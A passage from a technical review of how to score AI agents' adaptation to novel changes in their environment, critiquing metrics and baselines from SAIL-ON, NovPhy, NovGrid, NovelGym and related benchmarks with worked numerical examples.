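| Attribute, easy | 70.5% | 62.3% | 8.2 |
| Attribute, medium | 94.4% | 68.5% | 25.9 |
| Attribute, hard | 61.5% | 46.2% | 15.3 |
| Representation, easy | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
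| Representation, medium | 78.1% | 50.9% | 27.2 |
| Representation, hard | 81.6% | 67.7% | 13.9 |

The agent won more often than its best competitor in eight of the nine altered conditions. However, it already led by 12.9 points before any novelty was introduced, and its lead averaged 12.1 points across the nine conditions. Most of its advantage after the novelty appeared could therefore come from playing Monopoly better rather than adapting better. The comparison is imperfect because the best competitor may be a different team in each row.

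Hard class novelties, such as new kinds of property or action, were the exception. The agent's win rate fell to 28.9%, barely above the 25% expected among four equal players. It correctly detected 48% of these novelties, twice the best competitor's share, but still won fewer games.

Win rates in a game with opponents also depend on how the novelty affects the opponents. The agent won 94.4% of games with medium attribute novelties, but this may be as much because its three rule-based opponents couldn't adapt and played worse as because the agent played well. Changing the opponents has a large effect even without a novelty. When two copies of the agent played in the same game, they won only 40.8% and 39.4% of the time. An evaluator should therefore give the baseline agent the same opponents as the agent under test.

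Some novelties can also prevent a Monopoly game from ending. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes one that leaves only two colour groups on the board. If two players each own half of the smaller group and neither will sell, nobody goes bankrupt. The tester has to decide beforehand how an unfinished game affects the win rate.

### A weak baseline flatters every agent

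The later Monopoly agent in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* had an NRP between 113% and 152% after onset in all nine combinations of novelty type and difficulty. The paper takes this as evidence that the agent handles such novelties perfectly. But the baseline is a fixed win rate of 65%, and the agent's score before onset was already between 122% and 150%. (The paper labels these two scores M4 and M3. In the client documentation, both labels refer to performance after onset.)

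An agent that starts so far above the baseline can get worse and still pass. With medium relation novelties, which change a fixed relationship between things in the game, NRP fell from 132% to 122%, as the win rate dropped from about 86% to 79%. The scores are also noisy. Before onset the game is the same in all nine combinations, yet the agent's win rate ranges from 79% to 98%, so changes of a few points after onset mean little. No agent can score above 154%, which means winning every game.

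The same paper contains a better comparison, in which the developers ran the agent with and without its novelty-handling component.

| Novelty | With novelty handling | Without | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% | 76.4% | 0.52 |
| Relation | 81.9% | 68.5% | 0.54 |
| Interaction | 89.6% | 72.5% | 0.55 |

The version that couldn't handle novelty still won more than 65% of its games in every row, so it would also have an NRP above 100%. Novelty handling added 7 to 17 points, which is respectable but far less striking than an NRP of 150%. The developers ran this test themselves on novelties they had implemented, so it lacks the independence of the external evaluation. An outside evaluator could make the same comparison independently by asking each team for a version of its agent with adaptation switched off.

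Snorkel AI uses the same kind of baseline, also arguing that raw reward doesn't separate learning from the strength of the underlying model. Its *gain* score is the system's reward minus the reward of the same system run without memory of earlier tasks, so a powerful model that learns nothing gets a high reward but no gain.

When no such version exists, a tester can check by applying the PTI formula to the pre-novelty instances. For the 2021 Monopoly agent and its best competitor, this gives 76.5 / (76.5 + 63.6) = 0.55. A PTI of 0.55 after onset would then mean that the agent had not improved relative to its competitor, even though the score is above 0.5. The smart-home agent needs this check too, because its developers had tuned its classifier more carefully than the baseline's, and it was often slightly ahead before onset.

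A baseline can also be weak because it doesn't keep learning. The smart-home baseline is never retrained, so it can't recover, and any program that keeps learning has an advantage over it. Beating it shows that learning helped, but not that the agent needed special methods for handling novelty. *NovGrid* (2022), a set of small grid worlds for testing reactions to novelty, uses a tougher baseline, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that continues to learn from rewards after the change. Evaluators who want to know whether a novelty-aware design is worthwhile should include a baseline of this kind.

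### Scores near zero and arbitrary scales

Ratios become unstable when the baseline's performance is close to zero, which happens with the most damaging novelties. Suppose the agent wins 10% of the altered games. If the baseline wins 1%, the ratio is 10, and if it wins 0.1%, the ratio is 100. A single trial with such a large ratio can dominate the average of a whole set. If the baseline wins no games, the ratio is undefined.

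A share can't exceed 1, which is probably why several of the programme's scores use it, but it can hide differences between agents. Against a baseline that wins nothing, an agent that wins 2% of its games scores 1, the same as an agent that wins them all. The share is also undefined when both agents score zero. Pinto and colleagues set it to 0 whenever the agent's late performance is zero, which is why A has a row of zeros on novelty 15. The rule gives an agent that never scored a point the same double-ended score as one that started well and then fell to zero.

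Averaging performance over all the trials before dividing makes a zero in the denominator less likely. Plain differences avoid the problem altogether. The agent in the worked example finished 30 points above the baseline, which would still be meaningful if the baseline won no games. Short windows make the problem worse because their win rates are noisy. With a true win rate of 50%, a ten-game window has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Averaging 50 such trials reduces it to about 2 points.

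The size of a share also depends on where zero is on the scoring scale. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the share, but adding a constant does. If the game in the example gave every player an extra half point, the late scores would be 1.00 and 0.70, and asymptotic PTI would drop from 0.714 to 0.588 even though nobody played differently. With negative scores, the formula can give a value above 1, which can't be a share. If the agent earns 30 in a betting game and the baseline loses 10, the result is 30 / (30 − 10) = 1.5.

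Accuracy has a natural zero, but an agent's share of the combined accuracy is hard to interpret when both it and the baseline do well. An agent with 98% accuracy makes half as many errors as a baseline with 96%, yet its PTI is only 0.505. An agent with 4% accuracy has a PTI of 0.667 against a baseline with 2%, although the gap is also two points.

*NovGrid* subtracts a random agent's performance from its scores, so zero means no better than random. Its *asymptotic adaptive performance* is how far above random the agent finally performs. Its *resilience* is how far above random the agent performs when it encounters the novelty without adapting. In one test the baseline agent's resilience was only 0.0531, so its training was almost useless after the novelty. If random play won 10% of the games in the worked example, subtracting it would raise asymptotic PTI from 0.714 to 0.8. The correction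 fails when the baseline does no better than random, because its adjusted score is then zero or negative.

### What a double-ended score of 0.5 can mean

An agent that wins 80% of its games throughout the post-novelty phase has a double-ended score of 0.5, and so does one that wins 20% throughout, though the first may have adapted at once and the second not at all. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge this. They take B's score of 0.49 on novelty 18 to mean that it adapted as soon as the novelty began, but its 0.50 on novelty 15 to mean that it didn't improve.

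Comparing the agent with the baseline in the same early window helps distinguish an agent that adapted at once from one that ignored the novelty. If the agent and the baseline were equally strong before onset, the initial PTI should be well above 0.5 for an agent that adapted at once and near 0.5 for one that ignored the novelty.

On novelty 15, B took 8.32 levels on average to declare novelty, so it probably hadn't detected the change for much of the ten-level early window. Yet it scored as well in that window as in the last ten levels. Perhaps it adjusted its play before it declared novelty. A simpler explanation is that this novelty hurt B's usual way of playing less than it hurt the baseline's. In that case, B's asymptotic score of 0.74 would reflect robustness rather than adaptation.

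A score above 0.5 can also mislead, because worse performance at onset raises the score. If two agents both finish with a 50% win rate, but one fell to 5% at onset and the other only to 40%, their double-ended scores are 0.91 and 0.56, although the second agent did better throughout. Agent A's 0.53 on novelty 4 may be a mild case of this. Its improvement of about 13% was statistically significant, but it ended only level with the baseline, so it had probably started below it.

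An agent may also improve for reasons unrelated to the novelty. If it learns during a trial, it would often play better in its hundredth game than in its tenth even if the rules never changed. Trials without novelty measure this improvement. If the double-ended score over the same stretch of an unchanged game is 0.53, then a score of 0.53 after a novelty is no evidence of adaptation.

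## Scoring how fast performance recovers

Two agents can finish a trial at the same level of performance even if one fails many more tasks along the way. Suppose both normally pass 80% of their tasks, fall to 20% when a novelty begins and later return to 80%. In a trial with 40 altered tasks, one agent recovers after 5 of them and the other after 30.

| Pass rate over | Quick agent | Slow agent |
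|---|---|---|
| The last 10 tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The last 20 tasks | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All 40 tasks | 0.725 | 0.35 |

The agents perform the same on the last 10 tasks, so NRP and asymptotic PTI over that window wouldn't distinguish them. Their results differ over the last 20 tasks only because the slow agent was still failing for half of them.

### Area under the success curve

The *success curve* plots the pass rate on the first altered task, the second and so on, averaged over trials. The area under it, which *NovPhy* abbreviates to AUS, is its average height:

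- quick agent: (5 × 0.2 + 35 × 0.8) / 40 = 0.725
- slow agent: (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 40 = 0.35

The area needs no threshold and is defined even for an agent that never recovers, which would score 0.2 here. Noise also has little effect on it. Running 40 trials with 40 altered tasks each gives 1,600 results, so the standard error is at most about 0.013 if the results are independent.

However, the area combines the size of the drop, the speed of recovery and the final level in one number. An agent that passes a constant 72.5% of altered tasks gets the same area as the quick agent, even though its performance never recovers. The area also depends on trial length. With 200 altered tasks, the two agents would score 0.785 and 0.71, so a large difference in recovery speed would look small.

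Converting the area into *tasks lost* solves the second problem. The quick agent loses (0.8 − 0.725) × 40 = 3 tasks compared with its normal performance, and the slow one loses 18. Both numbers stay the same in a trial of 200 tasks. An agent that never recovers loses 24 tasks out of 40 and 120 out of 200, which is reasonable because its losses continue. The conversion works less well if the novelty makes normal performance unattainable, because even a perfectly adapted agent then keeps losing tasks.

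### Which agents adapted in NovPhy

*NovPhy* reports the area together with the pass rate over the last 20 of its 40 altered tasks. Readers can calculate the pass rate over the first 20 by doubling the area and subtracting the pass rate over the last 20.

Six of its learning agents are versions of either DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, or Relational, which adds a module for relations between objects. Each program has a version that doesn't learn during trials, one that continues ordinary training after onset, and one with NAPPING, a component designed for open-world learning. The table shows how the pass rate changed from the first half of the altered tasks to the second. In each trial, a half is 20 tasks for the agents but only two for the human players.

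| Novelty | DQN with NAPPING | Relational with NAPPING | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Fan | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.45 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.85 |
| Stronger updraught | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.78 |
| Magnetic wood | 0.53 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.72 | 0.47 → 0.69 |
| Slingshot on the right | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.97 |
| Inverted gravity | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.92 |
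| Updraught turned downward | 0.39 → 0.45 | 0.44 → 0.54 | 0.40 → 0.78 |
| Storm | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.56 → 0.76 |

The designers conclude that both NAPPING agents adapted to five of the eight novelties, the exceptions being the moved slingshot, inverted gravity and the storm. The evidence is strongest for the fan and the magnetic wood. With the fan, DQN's late pass rate was 0.06 without learning, 0.21 with ordinary training and 0.73 with NAPPING, so ordinary training restored little within 40 tasks. The evidence is weakest for the new colour, because DQN could mostly handle it without learning.

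The designers credit a simpler agent, Naive Adapt, with adapting to the same five novelties. It searches for a combination of target, trajectory and delay that solves a task, then reuses that combination until it fails. But its late pass rate was only 0.10 with the stronger updraught and 0.11 with the fan. "Adapted" therefore describes both agents that recovered most of their performance and agents that recovered very little.

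No agent adapted to the moved slingshot or inverted gravity. The designers blame the trajectory planner they supplied, which calculates where to release the bird under normal conditions. The NAPPING agents kept using it after its calculations had become wrong. The random agent, which doesn't use the planner, had the highest pass rate under inverted gravity, at 3%. The NAPPING agents failed because they lacked a way to express the solution, not because they were slow to recover, and a much longer trial would probably not have helped them. In the storm, the versions that didn't learn did slightly better than the NAPPING versions, at 0.27 and 0.29 compared with 0.21 and 0.20, though the differences are within the margin of error.

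Magnetic wood was the only novelty on which any agent beat the human players. Two agents had late pass rates of 0.75 and 0.72, compared with 0.69 for humans, but these leads are small relative to the agents' margins of error of about 0.15. The late rates also cover the agents' 21st to 40th altered tasks but the humans' third and fourth. Neither agent reached the human level within its first four altered tasks. A fair comparison of speed would cut off both success curves after the same number of tasks. With a cutoff of four, even the quick agent from the example would have an area of only 0.2.

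### Counting tasks until performance is back in range

The most direct measure of recovery speed is the number of instances until performance returns to a set band around its normal level. *RESMETRIC* (2025), which presents measures from resilience engineering, calls this the *dip length* and suggests it for agents such as service robots that need to resume normal work quickly.

The width of the band can affect the score as much as the agent does. Suppose an agent recovers gradually, with a pass rate of 0.8 − 0.6 × e^(−t/10) after t altered tasks.

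| Counts as recovered at | Pass rate required | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 0.72 | 20 tasks |
| 95% of normal | 0.76 | 27 tasks |
| 99% of normal | 0.792 | 43 tasks |

In a trial with 40 altered tasks, the strictest band would make this agent look as if it had never recovered.

Noise can make an agent seem to have recovered when it hasn't, or hide a real recovery. A single task gives only a pass or a fail, so the tester has to average over several tasks before checking whether performance is in the band. If a rule counts an agent as recovered once it passes at least 8 of 10 consecutive tasks, an agent stuck at a 50% pass rate will meet it by luck in about 5% of ten-task blocks. Over four separate blocks, that agent would seem to recover in 20% of trials, and checking every run of ten tasks would raise that rate. An agent that is truly back at 80% falls short in 32% of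 blocks, so a rule that also required agents to stay in the band would reject many real recoveries.

Averaging the success curve over many trials before checking the band reduces noise, but it can hide what happened in individual trials. If an agent immediately returns to 80% in half its trials and stays at 20% in the other half, its average curve is flat at 50%. The tester would record no recovery, even though the agent recovered in half the trials.

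Trials in which the agent never recovers raise the same problem as missed detections, and survival curves work here too. *RESMETRIC* also defines a *recovery rate*, which is 1 divided by the dip length. It is 0.2 for the quick agent and 0.033 for the slow one, and a tester can give 0 to an agent that never recovers. But occasional very fast recoveries inflate the average rate. An agent that recovers after one task in half its trials and never in the rest has an average rate of 0.5, the same as one that always recovers after two tasks.

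### Counting steps until performance settles

Reinforcement-learning studies usually let an agent train after the novelty appears until its performance stops changing much. *NovGrid* defines *adaptive efficiency* as the number of interactions with the changed world before performance converges. It defines *one-shot adaptive performance* as how well the agent does after a single episode in the changed world, so this measure doesn't require a rule for deciding when performance has converged.

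The paper demonstrates both measures on an ordinary learning agent in a world where one of two keys opens a door. After 500,000 steps of training, the other key opened the door instead. The agent's performance fell almost to zero, rose to 0.22 after one episode of experience, and took about 300,000 steps to converge, at a reward of 0.8. Adaptive efficiency depends on the agent's final level, so an agent that soon levels off at poor performance looks more efficient than one that keeps improving. Testers should therefore report the final level alongside adaptive efficiency.

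Some novelties don't lower performance, so there is no recovery to measure. If a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that always fetches the key first still reaches its goal. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a later account of NovGrid, explains that an agent can't observe the novelties directly and must experience them. An agent that never tries the door without the key won't find the shortcut, and recovery time doesn't measure this failure.

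*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) reports adaptive efficiency with a threshold of 0.95. It also adds *update efficiency*, the number of times the agent revises its policy before performance settles. An agent that practises in a learned model of the world can make many revisions per step of real experience, so the two measures can differ greatly.

Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, propose five measures for agents in a grid world inspired by Minecraft:

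- *Pre-novelty asymptotic performance* is the success rate once training on the normal task has converged.
- *Novelty impact* is that success rate minus the success rate immediately after onset.
- *Time to adapt* is the time until performance converges again.
- *Asymptotic adaptation performance* is the success rate at that point.
- *Post-adaptation efficiency* is the average time to solve the task before onset minus the average time after adaptation.

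Post-adaptation efficiency is defined to be positive when the agent becomes faster, but the published results use the opposite sign. The hybrid agents score about +117 to +123 steps when they must use an axe to break trees, and −3 when a chest offers a shortcut.

The table shows results for two of the four agents, averaged over ten runs. The hybrid agent plans its actions and uses reinforcement learning only when a step in its plan fails. The transfer agent continues training a network that was first trained on the normal task. Both succeeded every time before onset.

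| Novelty | Impact, hybrid | Impact, transfer | Steps to adapt, hybrid | Steps to adapt, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 0.69 | 1.00 | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Trader needs more distance | 0.50 | 0.94 | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fence around trees | 0.41 | 1.00 | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| Crafting table on fire | 1.00 | 1.00 | 252,000 | 127,200 |

The paper states that hybrid agents adapted faster to every novelty, but the transfer agent needed half as many steps as they did to adapt to the burning table novelty. Impact is also a poor guide to recovery time. Three of the novelties reduced the transfer agent's success rate to zero, but it took between 114,240 and 701,760 steps to adapt to them.

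Success rates after adaptation range only from 0.92 to 1.00, largely because of the convergence rule. The rule requires a success rate of at least 90% over the last five epochs of 4,800 steps each, a minimum average reward, and no better result in the five epochs before those. Since every agent has to reach about the same level, adaptation time provides nearly all the information for comparing them.

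The rule also sets a minimum time of 5 × 4,800 = 24,000 steps. The transfer agent's reported time with the chest is exactly this minimum, although the chest barely lowered its success rate. Subtracting the minimum changes comparisons between agents. With the axe, the transfer agent took 1.7 times as many total steps as the hybrid, but 2.0 times as many beyond the minimum.

Times from different papers are even harder to compare. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) introduced the hybrid method and reported about 2,350 steps for one version of it on another axe novelty. The minimum in *NovelGym* is ten times that. The learning algorithms and tasks also differ, so the longer time doesn't show that the later agent was slower.

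*RAPid-Learn* also shows the problem with agents that never converge. For one novelty, a new kind of rubber tree, it reports neither a time nor a final success rate for two comparison agents because they "did not converge". The same version of the hybrid needed about 28,500 steps for this novelty, more than three times as many as for any other. Averaging only the available times would therefore exclude the hardest novelty from those two agents' averages but not from the hybrid's. A tester can avoid this by setting a maximum number of steps in advance and reporting the success rate at that point for every agent, including those that have not converged.

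### Whether an agent learns to recover faster

SAIL-ON's trials can't show whether an agent recovers faster with practice, because the tester resets the agent after each trial. Forty trials with the same novelty therefore all measure a first encounter. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2018, studied this question by having agents keep what they had learned as they moved through a sequence of tasks, some of which returned later.

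*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's *performance recovery* measure. After each drop in performance, the tester counts the learning experiences the agent needs to get back to its earlier level, then fits a straight line to these counts over the agent's lifetime. The slope of the line is the score. For example, recovery times of 30, 24, 16 and 10 give a slope of −6.8, so each recovery takes about seven fewer experiences than the one before. An agent that always recovers in 5 experiences has a slope of 0, which looks worse even though the agent recovers faster every time.

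The programme's evaluators judged the measure unsuccessful and left it out of their final set of five. Some agents never returned to their earlier level. Noise also made it hard to tell when an agent had recovered, or what level to compare it with, and the slope compounds the noise in the individual recovery times. The score can also leave out failures to recover. If the agent in the example had never recovered from the third drop, a line through the other three recovery times would have a slope of −6.7, almost the same as before.

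The measure also needs many repetitions. In one of the programme's two main scenarios, each version of a task came up only once for learning, and in the other it came up three times. That leaves at most two returns per version, which is too few to show a meaningful trend.

The evaluators kept a simpler measure of speed, *sample efficiency*. It compares an agent's final performance, and how much experience the agent needs to reach it, with the same numbers for an agent trained on that task alone. The tester must identify when performance has levelled off, which the evaluators also found difficult. Baker and colleagues recommend setting a performance threshold for each environment, even a simple one, to determine whether an agent has learned the task.

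Even a reliable slope would measure something different from recovery in SAIL-ON. Performance in a lifelong-learning test can drop because the agent has partly forgotten a familiar task while learning others, whereas a novelty trial presents a change the agent hasn't met before. To test whether agents get better at handling new changes, a tester could give two copies of an agent the same series of different novelties, resetting only one copy before each novelty. If the copy that isn't reset loses fewer and fewer tasks compared with the other, its experience with earlier changes is probably helping. The order of the novelties should vary between runs, because a series that happens to get easier could look like learning.

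### Recovery in language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents mostly measure things related to recovery speed, not recovery time itself. Singh and colleagues score each terminal task as a pass or fail at the end, so an agent that works around a read-only directory after one failed command gets the same score as one that needs fifty attempts. Their analysis of individual runs is more informative about speed, because it shows that agents that adapted poorly more often repeated failed approaches and stopped early.

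The AGNI pipeline checks successful runs turn by turn, so a tester could count the commands between when an agent first encounters the change and when it adapts. The tester would have to count runs in which the agent gives up as unrecovered, because otherwise an agent could look fast by quitting.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) counts repeated errors after a change of interface. In one test, the command "go to" became "navigate to". Models fine-tuned on recordings of successful runs kept using the old command even after repeated error messages, while models without this fine-tuning almost never used old commands. The second group hadn't been trained to use the old commands, so their low count isn't evidence of faster recovery. The average number of old commands per task also doesn't distinguish an agent that makes five such errors and then stops from one that is still making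 them at the end.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) instead uses a fixed window of three decisions to check whether an agent operating software through its graphical interface returns to a workable path after straying from it. In a comparison of 1,035 runs, matched by task, timing and earlier progress, agents that returned in time completed 26% of tasks, compared with 13% for the rest (95% confidence interval for the difference: 8 to 18 percentage points). The paper doesn't claim that a quick return causes success, since an agent that copes well with a task may be more likely both to return quickly and to complete it. These agents were also recovering from their own mistakes, not from a change in the software.

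*AdaExploreBench* comes closest to a novelty trial, because its hidden rule changes partway through an episode. Wang and colleagues present the cases in small batches, which gives a performance curve for each agent, although their main results are averages over whole episodes. They also count how often an agent repeats its earlier experiments after the change. More repeats don't mean better recovery, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 16 repeats and scored 53 for accuracy, while Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 10 and scored 67.

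A tester could use the benchmark's control condition to measure recovery speed without choosing a band. For each batch, the tester would subtract performance with the change from performance without it. The point where the gap closes would give the recovery time, and the sum of the gaps would give the total loss.

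## Separating detection from adaptation, and scoring characterisation

An agent that recovers slowly may have noticed the novelty late, or it may have noticed at once and then adapted badly. A recovery score alone doesn't distinguish the two. SAIL-ON therefore compared system detection, in which the agent has to find the onset itself, with given detection, in which the tester reveals it.

### With and without the red light

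The programme used the name "red light" for the signal that reveals when the world changed, but not how. In the image tests that DARPA SAIL-ON describes, an agent without the red light classifies every image and also reports for each batch whether the world has changed. With the red light, the server first sends the identifier of the first novel image, so the agent only has to classify.

Suppose an agent normally wins 80% of its games, and a novelty lowers its win rate to 20%. If it isn't told about the novelty, the agent plays 10 altered games before it declares one. It then needs 5 more games to adjust, after which it wins 60%. The trial has 40 altered games.

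| Condition | Games at 20% | Games at 60% | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given detection | 5 | 35 | 22 |
| System detection | 15 | 25 | 18 |

At its normal rate the agent would have won 32 games. The loss divides as follows:

1. Total loss under system detection: 32 − 18 = 14 wins
2. Cost of late detection: 22 − 18 = 4 wins
3. Loss that remains with perfect detection: 32 − 22 = 10 wins

If the baseline agent also wins 80% of normal games, the corresponding NRP ratios are 0.69 and 0.56. The remaining 10 lost wins all result from imperfect adaptation only if an ideal agent could still win 80% of the altered games. If no agent could win more than 60% of them, 8 of the 10 lost wins were unavoidable.

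The performance lost to late detection equals the delay multiplied by the improvement from adaptation, here 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4. An agent that can't adapt therefore shows no gap between the conditions, even if it never detects anything. An agent that learns continuously and ignores the red light shows no gap either. The tester has to interpret the gap alongside the detection delay, and it helps to calculate the gap separately for trials with correct detections, missed detections and false alarms.

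The programme's metrics M3 and M4 appear to be this pair of scores. DARPA SAIL-ON lists system detection and given detection as test conditions and defines both metrics with a single NRP formula, but doesn't specify which metric applies to which condition. A report should therefore name the condition rather than rely on the M3 or M4 label.

The formula also uses only the last 100 instances of each trial, which can hide the effect of late detection. In the example, the agent wins 60% of its last ten games under both conditions, so a score over those games would reflect missed detections but not late ones. If the agent missed the novelty in a fifth of its trials, its late win rate under system detection would average 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%, a gap of 8 points. To include the effect of delay, the tester has to score the whole post-novelty phase.

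The comparison requires the same agent in both conditions, preferably on the same trials. *NovPhy* includes both conditions, but no agent played in both, so its results can't measure how much late detection reduced any agent's performance.

### Detection without recovery, and recovery without detection

Some novelties have no effect on the task, so an agent that detects them has nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recorded an agent that builds a pogo stick in PolyCraft, the Minecraft-like domain. They added 51 kinds of object, one kind per episode, that neither helped nor hindered the agent. Only two changes in the main dataset affected play: fences that blocked access to trees, and a new kind of tree that was more efficient to harvest.

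An agent can lose by reacting to a novelty. *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes how this happened in PolyCraft to Coltrane, an agent that Charles River Analytics built for SAIL-ON. In one test, the wall around the arena was made of a different kind of block. Coltrane detected the change perfectly, but its score over the last ten games was 0, compared with a normal mean of 173,000. An agent that hadn't noticed the change would probably have done better. The developers suspect that Coltrane's planner ran out of time because it had so many new objects to consider.

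Coltrane had a perfect detection score on all eight novelties in that test, but its later performance varied widely. It scored 178,000 with an axe that made chopping trees take less effort, and 62,000 when rubber took less effort to get from some trees, which should have made the task easier. It scored 0 when fences surrounded the trees. In a separate evaluation with novelties that the developers hadn't seen, Coltrane detected 64% of them but completed the pogo stick in only 34% of the altered games.

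Conversely, Holder and colleagues report that some agents in the programme withstood novelties without adapting, because their way of playing didn't depend on the detail that had changed. They conclude that performance after a novelty doesn't depend directly on accurate detection, and that agents have to divide their resources between detection and performance.

Testers should therefore report harmless novelties separately. For these, a good agent that normally plays as well as the baseline has an NRP of about 1 in both conditions. A drop from an agent's normal level suggests that its own reaction to the novelty caused the drop. Averaging harmless novelties with harmful ones would understate how useful detection is when the agent has to change its behaviour.

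### What NovPhy's human players noticed

The results from the 47 people who played *NovPhy* test more directly whether noticing a novelty helps. The designers compared the pass rates of players who correctly detected a novelty with those of players who never reported it, leaving out anyone who had raised a false alarm. They couldn't make this comparison for nearly all of the 40 combinations of scenario and novelty, because no players had missed the change.

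One exception was the stronger updraught in levels where a single shot has to hit the target. The designers found no significant difference in results between players who reported this change and those who never did. The updraught is invisible until a bird flies through it, and a slightly different aim is enough to compensate. Players who never reported it may have just corrected a miss, as they would in any level.

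In rolling levels where the updraught pushed downward, players who had noticed the change did significantly better than those who hadn't. These levels require a considerably different shot, so small corrections to the usual one are less likely to work.

The designers also correlated detection delay with the pass rate on the last two tasks, counting a missed novelty as a delay of five tasks. Five combinations had significant correlations, all between −0.6 and −0.7, so players who noticed the novelty later tended to have lower pass rates on those tasks. When the designers used the pass rate over all four altered tasks, only the correlation for magnetic wood in sliding levels remained significant.

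This evidence is weak. Each player saw ten of the 40 combinations, so each combination had only about 12 players. With so few players, finding no significant difference for the stronger updraught doesn't show that noticing it made no difference. Chance alone could also produce about two significant correlations in 40 tests, although it is unlikely to produce five that all point the same way.

The correlations also don't show that early detection caused better play, since a skilled player may both notice changes sooner and aim better. A tester could find out by adding a given-detection condition for people, telling half the players when the change occurs. If detection itself matters, the informed players should do better than the others with the downward updraught and about as well as them with the stronger one.

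### Naming the level or type of novelty

Characterisation is harder to score than detection because there are many ways to describe a change. Pinto and colleagues left it to future work but divided it into whether the agent correctly identifies what is novel and whether it understands the novelty's effect. *NovPhy* also left it out.

The simplest way to score characterisation is to ask the agent for a category. Holder and colleagues report that in SAIL-ON's final phase, agents had to characterise novelties by the novelty hierarchy, in a language that the agent and domain teams had agreed on. This makes answers easy to mark, but it also gives the agent a list of possible answers, which it would not have outside the test.

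If one category of novelty is common, an agent can score well by always guessing it. Loyall and colleagues tested Coltrane on 11 Monopoly novelties and scored how well it identified the type. They list four categories: six novelties concern prices, two concern dice, two the layout of the board and one the colours of properties. If these are the types the agent had to name, always answering "prices" would be right for 6 of the 11 novelties, or 55%. Averaging accuracy across the four categories would reduce that score to 25%, the same as random guessing.

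Coltrane did much better. It had a perfect F1 score for type on seven novelties and failed completely on only one, higher charges on the street-repair cards. But its developers had chosen these novelties to cover what Coltrane could detect and reason about, and had already given it models of dice, cards, prices, colours and the board. The test shows that it can choose correctly among kinds of change its developers expected.

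The external evidence on Coltrane's characterisations is much less specific. In the earlier Monopoly evaluation, an independent evaluator ran about 120 trials with novelties unknown to the developers. The published results cover detection delay, the share of novelties detected (66%) and the win rate after onset (52%, compared with 50% before), but not characterisation. According to the abstract of a later paper, *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), a formal external evaluation and the team's own demonstrations showed accurate characterisation. The abstract gives neither a score nor a scoring rule. The evaluators may have used the hierarchy, since the programme required it in the final phase, but identifying the correct level would be a much weaker result than correctly describing the new rules.

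An agent can also report the wrong level even though it understands the novelty. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* classifies a broken sensor that sends no data as a new relation, but one that sends false data as a new interaction. An agent that correctly concludes that its sensor has failed could still report the wrong level. Conversely, "prices" is a correct answer whether rents rise tenfold or fall by half, although these changes call for opposite strategies.

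### Discovering new classes

In image recognition, characterising a novelty can mean sorting unfamiliar pictures into new classes. The standard image test in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme puts all unfamiliar images into a single "unknown" class. The programme's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* describes a protocol in which the agent starts with K known classes and one unknown class, and adds a new class whenever it can consistently recognise that certain unknown images belong together. After discovering D classes, it chooses among K + D + 1 classes. The programme's software supports this protocol, but DARPA didn't use it in its evaluations.

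Feeney and colleagues ran a similar test on their PolyCraft images. The programs received labelled examples of five classes and had to sort a second set of images from those classes and five new ones. The table compares the best program with one that used the same sorting method but was not trained on PolyCraft images.

| Program | All classes | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PolyCraft images | 72.3% | 83.9% | 41.9% |
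| Not trained on them | 30.5% | 32.4% | 25.7% |

The best program's overall accuracy of 72.3% hides how poorly it handled new classes, because only about 28% of the images in the second set were new. A program that matched it on the known classes but put every new image into a known class would still have an overall accuracy of about 61%. Many of the errors were of this kind, with new objects grouped with ordinary scenes. Accuracy on the new classes is therefore the number to report.

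Even the 41.9% depended on the researchers telling the programs how many new classes there were. The programs also had all the images during training, so the test doesn't measure how soon an agent could recognise a new class during a trial.

Grouping images correctly doesn't show that the agent can use what it has found. It may recognise that ten pictures show the same new tree without knowing that the tree is more efficient to harvest. In this test the agent had nothing to use, because none of the five new object classes affected the pogo-stick task.

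### Predicting how the changed world behaves

A more demanding test is to have the agent predict what will happen next. Coltrane suits this test because it characterises a novelty by altering its own model of the game. For example, when the purchase price of one property doubles, it considers the possibilities that only that price has doubled, that the property's rents have doubled too, or that all the prices in its colour group have. Each explanation predicts different values for amounts that Coltrane hasn't yet seen, and Coltrane drops the explanations that later observations contradict. For changes to the board, it sometimes keeps thousands of explanations at once.

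Loyall and colleagues didn't publish scores for such predictions, but a tester could collect them by asking the agent for prices or rents that haven't yet come up in play. The questions have to cover both what changed and what didn't. One of Coltrane's novelties cut the price of every red property to a quarter. Three of Monopoly's 22 coloured properties are red, so an agent that noticed nothing would still predict 19 prices correctly, or 86%. An agent that thought all prices had fallen to a quarter would get the three red ones right and the other 19 wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged properties exposes both mistakes.

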